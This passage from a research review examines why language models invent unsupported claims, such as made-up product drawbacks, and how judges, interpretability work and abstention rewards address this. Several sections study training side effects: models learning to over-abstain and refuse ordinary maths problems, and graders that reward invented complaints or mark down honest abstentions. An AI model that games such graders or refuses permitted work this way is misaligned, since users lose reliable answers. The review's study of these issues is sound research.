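The improvement fits the attention hypothesis but doesn't prove it, because a marker also shows the model where to look, which would help a human reader too. The models date from 2025, and newer ones probably score higher. The task also supplies a complete document for comparison, whereas a model reading the shopper's twenty reviews can compare them only with its expectations about what reviewers might have mentioned.

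#### Missing facts in clinical notes

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied a more realistic version of the problem. Doctors increasingly use AI to write notes from recorded consultations, and a second model, the judge, may check the notes against the transcript. The researchers built 500 pairs of notes, one accurate and one with a single error. The error was a missing fact in 298 pairs and an added or altered fact in 202.

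A judge succeeded on a pair if it gave the flawed note a lower score, so guessing would succeed about half the time. Eight judge designs succeeded on 79% to 94% of the pairs with added or altered facts, but on only 50% to 63% of those with missing facts. Rewording the instructions and combining several judgements by vote did not make the judges usable for finding omissions. The researchers cite a separate study in which doctors caught omissions about as often as other errors, so the difficulty may be particular to models.

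Markers can't help here, because a judge would have to find the omission before it could place them. Having the model list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note worked better. The most sensitive version still missed most of the notes with omissions, detecting 36.9% of them, and it wrongly flagged 6.2% of the accurate notes.

These results are more encouraging for detecting stock criticism, because an invented drawback is an addition to the source, and judges were good at spotting additions and alterations. The judge can compare a particular claim, such as "the battery is weak", with the text. A model that is bad at noticing that the reviews contain no complaints may therefore be fairly good at noticing that nobody made a particular complaint, once someone has written it down. However, the study's figures combine additions with altered facts. Altered facts may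 be easier to catch, so the success rate for invented drawbacks alone could be lower.

### How a model settles on answering

These experiments infer what happens inside a model mostly from its answers. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) instead measured the choice between answering and abstaining directly, just before the model wrote its first token. They used ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and three sets of questions. Some questions had no known answer, some came with a passage that didn't contain the answer, and some required several documents, one of which the researchers had removed. Each set also included questions the models could answer.

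A model's next-token probabilities come from a score for each token in its vocabulary. The researchers sorted the vocabulary into tokens that begin an abstention, such as the start of "Unanswerable", and all the rest. They then defined a margin:

Δ = (score of the likeliest answering token) − (score of the likeliest abstaining token)

A positive margin means the model leans towards answering. Probabilities are proportional to the exponential of the scores, so a margin of Δ makes the answering token e^Δ times as probable as the abstaining token. On one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25, so its most likely answering token was e^3.25, or about 26, times as probable as its most likely abstaining token. The sign of the margin matched whether the models then answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases.

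The margin helped distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones. In a random pair with one of each, the answerable question had the higher margin about 81% of the time on average, compared with 50% by chance. Yet 27% of the unanswerable questions had a positive margin, with rates ranging from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B.

Nguyen and colleagues describe this as a tendency to answer despite internal signs that no answer exists. But the models made the opposite mistake just as often, leaning towards abstention on 32% of the answerable questions. On this evidence, small models are poor at matching their caution to the question, rather than too eager to answer.

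#### Finding the parts responsible

Each token's score is close to a sum of contributions from the model's attention heads, which bring in information from earlier text, and its MLP sublayers, which process the information at each position. The margin is therefore also close to a sum, in which some components push towards answering and others towards abstaining. If one group added 5 and the other subtracted 1.75, the margin would be 3.25.

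To find the components that mattered, the researchers:

1. attached an adjustable gate to every component, which could let its output through or block it, and left the rest of the model unchanged;
2. adjusted all the gates together to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones;
3. repeated the adjustment twice from that point, once with extra pressure to open every gate and once with extra pressure to close every gate;
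4. kept the components whose gates resisted the pressure.

They labelled a component "commitment-promoting" if its gate stayed open under pressure to close, and "abstention-promoting" if its gate stayed closed under pressure to open. Together, the two types made up a median of 5.2% of a model's components.

The components that promote commitment tended to come earlier. Even when the model correctly abstained, the margin grew in favour of answering through the first 80% of the layers and only then fell sharply. When the model answered an unanswerable question, the fall came later and was too small to make it abstain.

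#### Turning the components up

The researchers then multiplied the output of each group by up to three. The table shows the average effect on both kinds of mistake.

| Change to the model | Abstained on answerable questions | Answered unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 29.6% |
| Commitment-promoting components amplified | 21.0% | 41.8% |
| Abstention-promoting components amplified | 41.5% | 19.7% |

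Amplifying each group had the effect its name suggests, which is good evidence that the components affect the decision. But the two error rates add up to between 61% and 63% in every row, so amplification changed how readily the models answered without making them better at telling which questions had answers. Similarly, a fuller request for criticism mostly changed the threshold at which models rejected programs.

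Amplifying the commitment-promoting components ten times or more almost eliminated wrongful abstention, but amplifying the abstention-promoting components by even 1,000 times did not eliminate unsupported answers. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the push towards abstaining is inherently weaker. They may be right, but amplification this extreme overwhelms nearly everything else in the model, so it is weak evidence of how the model normally works.

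The labels are also too simple. Removing the commitment-promoting components should have made the models abstain more, but switches from abstaining to answering (31.7%) far outnumbered switches the other way (3.4%). According to the researchers, this happened because these components also carry much of the information that separates answerable from unanswerable questions.

A further test suggests that the models don't fully use that information. The researchers trained a small classifier to predict from the selected components whether a question had an answer. It was right 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the sign of the margin. A classifier using the same number of other components scored about 69%, so the improvement came from the selected components, not just from the extra training. On two sets of questions left out of its training, the gain shrank to 6.9 points.

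Nguyen and colleagues measured the margin before the first token of an answer, but a model asked for pros and cons usually starts with the pros. Applying their method to the cons would mean measuring the margin between "None" and the most likely drawback just after the heading "Cons". If that margin fell as the number of favourable reviews grew, the model would be responding to the lack of complaints, even if it still wrote one.

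### Recognising the subject

A model could also be more likely to answer because the subject is familiar. In 2025, Anthropic described a mechanism in which recognising a name suppresses a default "I don't know". This usually helps, since a model has often learned something about a name it recognises. But it can recognise a name without having learned the fact in question, and Nguyen and colleagues cite work that traces some hallucinations to "I don't know" being suppressed in such cases.

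Writing a list of cons might trigger the same mechanism. The particular pair of headphones may be new to the model, but the brand, the type of product and the usual complaints are very familiar. If familiarity with the type is enough to suppress the default, the model would be more likely to invent drawbacks for common products and to write "none mentioned" for obscure ones. This is speculation, because the finding concerns names and facts, not criticism.

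## Training experiments that reward saying the source does not say

Nguyen and colleagues' results suggest that small models don't fully use their internal signs that a question has no answer. Training might help them use those signs more. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train a model on unanswerable questions paired with abstentions, which are responses that decline to answer. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and developers decide how much to reward an abstention.

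Most of these experiments teach a model to say "I don't know", which describes the model's knowledge rather than the source. Anyone can check a statement like "The reviews mention no drawbacks" by reading the reviews. It makes sense to give "I don't know" less credit than a right answer, because a better-informed model would have known. But if twenty favourable reviews contain no complaints, saying so is the best possible answer and can earn full marks.

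Rewarding a model for true answers can even make it less accurate about what the source says. If the model learned in pretraining that these headphones have a weak battery, that reward would encourage it to list the battery under "cons", even though no reviewer mentioned it.

### Fine-tuning on examples of abstention

*R-Tuning* (2023) is an early version of the fine-tuning approach. Developers ask the model a set of questions, then fine-tune it on the same questions, with "I don't know" as the target for those it got wrong. The resulting models were more accurate on the questions they answered than models that answered everything. Some of that improvement is automatic, since skipping hard questions raises the average accuracy on the rest.

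The method can go badly wrong on a new subject. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) built their own version, in which "I don't know" became the target if a model failed a factual question 256 times in a row. When they gave the fine-tuned model school mathematics problems, it abstained on 91.3% of them and got 2.4% right, compared with 83.0% before the training. Some of those abstentions may have been justified, because the model may have lost the ability to solve the problems. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same factual questions, without "I don't know" as a target, also cut the mathematics score, to 16.3%.

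*Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG* (2024) came closer to the shopper's case with Trust-Align, which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers to train models to answer from supplied documents and to refuse when the documents are inadequate. In *GRACE* (2026), Zhao, Zhu and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter Trust-Align model on questions about research papers. The model reported missing evidence 97.6% of the time when the passages lacked it, but answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly when the passages contained the evidence. Such a model would rarely invent a drawback, but it would also miss most of the real ones.

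#### Tracing abstention to single examples

*From Reweighting to Rewriting* looked for the training examples that affect abstention most. The researchers took 300 questions that a model should decline, mostly because nobody knows the answer or because the question assumes something false. They measured how probable the model considered a suitable abstention for each, and called the average f. They then estimated the influence of every training example z on f:

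influence(z) = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

Here ∇L(z) describes how the loss on the example changes with the model's parameters, ∇f does the same for abstention, and H⁻¹ adjusts for the curvature of the overall training loss. A positive score predicts that giving the example slightly more weight would make the model abstain more.

In one example with a positive score, the model was asked for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland and declined because she is fictional. In an example with a negative score, the model was asked whether two pieces of music were similar "or not something you know", and it compared them at length.

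The researchers selected 2.5% of the training data from each end of the ranking and retrained four models, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, after one of three changes:

- doubling the weight of the selected examples
- deleting them
- keeping the questions but rewriting the responses, either as abstentions or as attempts to answer

Doubling and deleting examples had weak effects that were sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting the responses as abstentions consistently made the models abstain more on unanswerable questions, and rewriting the responses as answers made the models abstain less. Both effects were larger than when the researchers rewrote examples chosen at random.

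Deleting a review summary that contains an unsupported complaint removes a bad example from the training data, but it doesn't show the model what to write when there are no complaints. SelSum, the summariser that invented a third of its cons, had no empty lists of cons in its training data. Replacing the unsupported complaints with "none mentioned" would supply the missing examples. This hasn't been tested for criticism, but Ramesh and colleagues did something similar when they edited references to non-existent scans out of radiology reports.

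The training helped mostly on questions similar to those used to choose the examples. Abstention rose most on questions with unknown answers or false premises, and much less on questions that left out necessary context. A request to "list the drawbacks" partly resembles both a question with a false premise and one with missing context, so it is unclear from this result how much the training would help with such requests.

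The researchers found no substantial loss of precision on abstention. In a parallel experiment on harmful requests, however, rewriting the most influential examples as refusals made one model safer on several tests but cut its score from 0.516 to 0.252 on a test of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

#### Abstention data for a large open model

The K2 Team at the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi published an unusually full account of abstention training in *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of six open models. The team built the data in four steps:

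1. Software collected passages from public sources, and a language model wrote six questions and answers from each.
2. Filters rejected faulty questions, including any that referred to "the passage" or "the source".
3. A language model reviewed the remaining questions. If an answer depended on a particular record, product version or date that the question didn't specify, the model replaced the answer with "[IDK]", for "I don't know".
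4. A model attempted each question four times, and the team kept only the attempts that were fully correct or abstained.

A question about a product's calories, for instance, could be labeled "[IDK]" even though the original passage gave the figure. The model doesn't see the passage during training, so it learns when its memory is unreliable, not how to read a text and report that something is missing.

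The team's data for reading long documents contains 6.48 million conversations, each with a question about a document. The team required every answer to be fully determined by passages in that document. To keep the answers valid, the instructions ruled out counts and lists of "all" the items of some kind, which excludes questions like "Which drawbacks do the reviewers mention?" The abstention data has no documents, so neither collection includes questions that the accompanying document doesn't answer. Other material in the training mix may include them.

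### How the reward treats an abstention

In GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, a model writes a group of answers to the same question. Training makes answers that earn more than the group's average reward more likely and those that earn less than the average less likely.

Suppose a model writes eight answers, of which two are right, four are wrong and two are abstentions. If a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, the average is 0.25. Abstentions and errors both score 0.25 below the average, so training discourages them equally.

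If each error instead scores −1, the average becomes (2 − 4)/8, or −0.25. An abstention still scores 0, which is now 0.25 above the average, while an error is 0.75 below it. The table also shows the K2 Team's rewards for questions with a known answer, where an abstention scores 0.25.

| Reward for right, abstaining, wrong | Right answer | Abstention | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
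| 1, 0, −1 | +1.25 | +0.25 | −0.75 |
| 1, 0.25, 0 | +0.69 | −0.06 | −0.31 |

GRPO also divides these differences by the spread of rewards in the group, which changes their size but not their signs.

With rewards of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, an abstention scores above the group's average whenever the group contains more wrong answers than right ones. This is the usual 50% break-even point for a one-point penalty. Wei and colleagues say that any group with an abstention and at least one right answer discourages abstention, but the eight answers above are a counterexample.

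#### Testing the rewards

Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on factual questions paired with documents from a search, and varied only the reward. Their two-level reward was 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, which has the same effect under GRPO as 1 and 0. The table shows the results on test questions from the same collection.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
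| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Abstention earns the same as an error | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Abstention earns −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| Abstention earns 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| Abstention earns 0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The two-level reward nearly eliminated abstention. Raising the reward for abstaining to 0 halved the errors and lowered accuracy by less than 4 percentage points. These results strongly support the scoring argument, because the models started identical and differed only in how the researchers rewarded them.

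Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 is the best reward for an abstention. This is unsurprising, because they judged the results by subtracting the share of wrong answers from the share of right ones, which also scores an abstention as 0. A hospital might prefer the bottom row. Since a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, guessing has a higher expected reward than abstaining if the chance of being right is above 25% when an abstention earns −0.5, above 50% when it earns 0 and above 75% when it earns 0.5.

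The training also carried over to mathematics far better than fine-tuning did. The model abstained on 2.7% of the school problems, compared with 91.3% after fine-tuning, and got 84.6% right, slightly more than before the training. This comparison covers only one new subject.

#### When the judge accepts a vague complaint

These rewards depend on someone being able to tell a right answer from a wrong one. When a model is asked for a list of cons, whether abstaining earns 0 or full marks can determine what the model learns.

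Suppose a model writes eight lists of cons for the favourable headphone reviews. Three report no drawbacks, and five contain an invented one. A judge who checks the reviews carefully rejects all five. The three empty lists then come out ahead whether their reward is 0 or 1, because no other list in the group gets a higher reward.

But suppose the judge finds three of the inventions plausible and gives them 1, and gives the other two −1. If an empty list scores 0, the average is (3 − 2)/8, or 0.125, and training discourages empty lists. If an empty list scores 1, the average is 0.5 and training encourages them. Treating "the reviews mention no drawbacks" as a correct answer therefore partly protects against a judge that accepts inventions, although the inventions it accepts still score as high as the truth.

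Wei and colleagues' reward wouldn't provide this protection, because a correct answer from memory also receives the full reward, even if the documents don't contain it.

### Problems with something missing

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, made declining to answer the correct response to some of their training problems. They had OpenAI's o3-mini make competition mathematics problems unsolvable, usually by removing a condition or making it vague. One problem gave the average of a list of consecutive whole numbers after one had been erased, and asked which number was missing. The altered version left out the starting number, so the erased number could be almost anything. A model trained in the ordinary way assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37. Models similarly supply missing information when they invent cons for a source that contains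 none.

Ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics made four small models abstain less often. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, abstained on 30% of one set of unanswerable problems before training and 8% afterwards. Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unsolvable ones. The reward was 1 for a correct solution or for "I don't know" on an unsolvable problem, and 0 for anything else. The table shows the results for the same model.

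| Test | Ordinary training | With 10% unsolvable problems |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable word problems: abstained | 8% | 85% |
| Unanswerable factual questions: abstained | 9% | 99% |
| School mathematics: correct | 90% | 85% |
| Competition mathematics (AMC 2023): correct | 57% | 50% |

The model improved on factual questions after training only on mathematics, and Shi and colleagues take this as evidence that it had learned to recognise the limits of its knowledge. But every factual question in the test was unanswerable, so a model that said "I don't know" to all factual questions would have scored 100%. The researchers didn't test answerable factual questions. The mathematics results show only that the model hadn't begun to refuse every mathematics question.

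Training on more unsolvable problems made the models abstain more and made most of them less accurate. When half the training problems were unsolvable, average accuracy fell from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% for Llama 3.1 8B. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, hardly abstained more when 10% of the problems were unsolvable and needed 30% to do so. This is probably because reinforcement learning can reward only what a model writes, so a model that never abstains in its attempts can't be rewarded for abstaining. Shi and colleagues told the models in every problem that they could say "I don't know", which would have helped produce the first few abstentions.

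Data quality was another limitation. In a manual check, about 13% of the problems o3-mini had altered were not properly unanswerable, so training on them could have rewarded the model for giving up.

#### Withholding the evidence from the documents

The method in *GRACE* comes closest to rewarding "the source does not say". Zhao and colleagues took questions with known supporting passages and, for half of them, included those passages among the documents. For the other half, they replaced the supporting passages with distracting ones that search software had found for the same question. Passages on an unrelated subject would have made the gap too easy to notice.

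The model had to choose between two formats. One quoted the evidence and gave an answer. The other stated that the evidence was insufficient and allowed an answer from memory. The reward had three parts:

- 0.5 for using either format correctly
- 1 more for choosing the right format
- a further amount for the quality of the quotation and answer, when the evidence was present and the model quoted it

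When the evidence was missing, the model earned a reward of 1.5 for saying so and 0.5 for answering as if it were present. An answer from memory earned nothing extra, even if it was correct. The table shows results on questions about research papers and on general questions that require several facts, before and after training.

| Model and test | Answered correctly when the evidence was present | Reported that the evidence was missing |
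|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, research papers | 78.8% → 74.3% | 42.2% → 74.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, general questions | 89.5% → 91.6% | 60.8% → 66.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, research papers | 70.6% → 70.1% | 30.7% → 74.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general questions | 27.4% → 88.9% | 89.2% → 44.6% |

On research papers, both models became much better at reporting missing evidence and lost little accuracy. On general questions, Llama went from abstaining far too often to abstaining too rarely, but its overall performance improved. Across the four tests, the trained models still failed to report missing evidence in 25% to 55% of cases.

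The 8-billion-parameter version of ARENA, another trained system in the comparison, answered 69.2% of the research-paper questions correctly when it had the evidence, but reported missing evidence only 0.4% of the time. Zhao and colleagues attribute the low reporting rate to a reward that made no allowance for missing evidence. The systems also differ in other ways, so this comparison isolates the effect of the reward less well than Wei and colleagues' does, but it supports the same conclusion.

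#### Adjusting the reward and naming what is missing

Two later methods try to improve on a fixed reward. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which concerns models that search for information, makes the reward for abstaining depend on the question. If the estimated chance that the model can answer correctly is p, abstaining earns 1 − p. When that chance is 20%, abstaining earns 0.8 and answering earns 0.2 on average. When it is 70%, abstaining earns 0.3 and answering averages 0.7. The method then lowers the reward for abstaining if the model has abstained too often across a batch of questions, and raises it if the model has abstained too rarely.

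For a list of cons, p would have to be the probability that the reviews contain a complaint, rather than that the headphones have a fault. Estimating p from the headphones would reintroduce the prior through the reward.

*Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) rewards a model both for abstaining and for correctly identifying what the question lacks. A model can learn to write "I don't know" without examining the question, and the reward for identifying what is missing addresses this weakness. The trained model has only 3 billion parameters but handled unanswerable questions about as well as some much larger systems, including DeepSeek-R1. A shopper who asks what reviewers criticised would also learn more from "all twenty reviews are favourable, and none discusses the battery" than from "none".

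### What developers report about their own models

The K2 Team used both methods on its largest model. During reinforcement learning, about a quarter of the 15,000 prompts for one specialised version called for abstention. On those, "[IDK]" received a reward of 1 and any attempt to answer received 0. On questions with a known answer, abstaining received 0.25. If both types of question were equally common, a model that couldn't distinguish them would average 0.625 by abstaining and at most 0.5 by answering. In that case the rewards favour abstaining, which is cautious but risks over-abstention.

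The team measured the effect with AA-Omniscience, a factual recall test run by the firm Artificial Analysis. The test reports how often a model answers correctly and, when it doesn't, how often it guesses instead of abstaining.

| Stage of training | Correct | Guessed on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 23.5% | 84.9% |
| Specialised version after reinforcement learning | 23.8% | 79.2% |
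| Merged with four other specialised versions | 24.5% | 65.1% |
| Final model, after further fine-tuning | 23.0% | 25.3% |

Wrong answers fell from about 65% of all questions to about 19%, without any gain in the model's knowledge. Most of the drop came after the reinforcement learning that targeted abstention. The final fine-tuning used a huge mixture of data, so the results don't show which part of it was responsible. The team also wrote its abstention examples with the prompt from AA-Omniscience. Some of the improvement may therefore be specific to that prompt, and the model might guess more when a user words the request differently.

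OpenAI's 2025 system card for GPT-5 describes related training, in which the company gave the model partly or wholly impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting this. When OpenAI removed the images from a set of questions about charts, GPT-5 still answered confidently 9% of the time, compared with 87% for the earlier o3. In Asadi and colleagues' Mirage study, versions of GPT-5 described missing images more than 60% of the time. The two tests used different questions and instructions, so both figures can be right, but the 9% evidently doesn't apply to missing images in general.

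The Model Spec, OpenAI's published guidelines for its models, ranks a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, the same order as the 1, 0 and −1 rewards. This ranking suits questions of fact, but it doesn't by itself make "the reviews mention no drawbacks" a right answer.

#### How much current models differ

The K2 Team's comparison with other models from 2026 shows how widely guessing varies:

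| Model | Correct | Guessed on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 45.5% | 89.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 42.7% | 92.6% |
| Inkling | 41.6% | 67.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40.1% | 39.4% |
| MiniMax M3 | 16.7% | 18.4% |

Claude Sonnet 5's knowledge was nearly as broad as GPT-5.6 Luna's, but it guessed less than half as often, so broad knowledge alone doesn't explain frequent guessing. Artificial Analysis found a similar spread among newer models in October and November 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on 50%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on 11%, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon on 4%.

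All these rates concern facts recalled from memory, so they are a poor guide to what a model does when its source lacks the answer. In Shan and colleagues' test of questions about products, GPT-5.5 abstained 97% of the time when the evidence was inadequate. The GPT-5.6 models, which the same company released soon afterwards, guessed about 90% of the time on AA-Omniscience. The comparison is loose because the models differ, but it suggests that a developer can make a model careful with sources without stopping it from guessing recklessly when it answers from memory.

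### Graders that mark an honest answer down

A grader that rewards a full list of cons would teach a model to invent them, and GPT-5's ratings of peer reviews gave some reason to worry about this. But *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* tested 14 open models as graders on pairs of answers to questions with supplied documents, and most favoured the shorter answer. Overall, the models picked the better answer only slightly more often than chance.

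The scoring method probably contributed to the preference for short answers. The researchers scored each answer by adding up the logarithms of the probabilities that a model gave to its tokens. If every token has a probability of 0.5, a 10-token answer scores −6.9 and a 50-token answer scores −34.7, regardless of content. Having a model write out a judgement, as GPT-5 did, doesn't automatically favour short answers in this way. The result therefore shows that some graders don't prefer fuller answers, but it doesn't tell us which kind a developer's grader will prefer.

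Graders can be trained to prefer answers that say the source lacks the needed information. Researchers created legal questions, removed the supporting passages, and collected answers from four models. They ranked answers such as "The provided context is insufficient to answer this question" above any that invented a sentence or statute. Training graders on these pairs, balanced for length and combined with more general ones, raised accuracy on the legal test by up to 25.6 percentage points. Graders trained mainly on criminal law from the Australian state of Victoria also improved by 16.2 points on questions about American housing law. This is some evidence that the training transfers, although both sets are legal questions with supplied passages.

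A grader that checks only whether the source supports each statement can penalize a model for saying that the source lacks the information. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) tested a widely used measure of this kind, RAGAS faithfulness, on 20 answers. It gave every answer less than full marks, even the five that a human reader considered entirely clean. The measure treats anything the source doesn't state as unsupported, including "I don't have that information." If a developer used it as a reward, the model would lose marks for honestly abstaining.

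### Abstaining on the cons alone

When the source contains no criticism, a shopper who asks for pros and cons needs a partial abstention, with the pros listed in full and "none mentioned" under "cons". The abstention rewards described above treat each response as either an answer or an abstention, so they don't reward a model for doing both at once.

Without training the models, Mohammadi tested whether they could answer part of a question and abstain on the rest. Each of 30 cases had a question in three parts, and in most of them the supplied text covered only one or two. One question was about a degree's tuition fees, living costs and rules on part-time work. Claude Haiku 4.5 made an unsupported claim on 71% of the parts that the text didn't cover, and Llama 3.1 8B on 90%. Adding a one-sentence instruction to answer only from the text cut these rates to 0% and 6%, so both models could abstain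 on some parts and answer others.

The remaining errors were exaggerations. One answer turned a statement that many job sites prohibit automated applications into a flat "no". With the instruction in place, a Claude Haiku judge found such additions in 2% of Haiku's answers to covered parts, and a stronger Claude judge found them in 17%. The plural "users" in "users complain that the headband pinches" is a similar exaggeration. A reward that only discouraged unsupported criticism might not correct such exaggerations, because the complaint has some support. The study is small, and one person wrote the cases and labelled the answers by hand.

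Training a model to leave the cons empty while still listing pros would require a reward that scores the two separately. If the reward is the share of supported statements, a response with nine accurate pros and one invented drawback gets 0.9. If the model writes "the reviews mention no drawbacks" instead, a measure like RAGAS would probably mark that sentence as unsupported and also give 0.9, so training would not favor the honest response. If the pros and cons each counted for half, and an accurate "none" earned full marks, the honest response would score 1 and the one with the invented drawback would score 0.5.

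*GRACE* suggests a method for building the training data. Developers could take sets of reviews that contain a complaint, such as the one about the headband, and make a copy of each set with the complaint removed. The right answer would be the headband for the original set and "none mentioned" for the edited one. The two sets would be nearly identical, so a model couldn't score well by always inventing a complaint or always answering "none mentioned". Someone would have to check the edited sets for criticism that the reviews imply without stating, like the cyclists' remarks about hearing traffic, because the training would otherwise penalize the model for noticing it.
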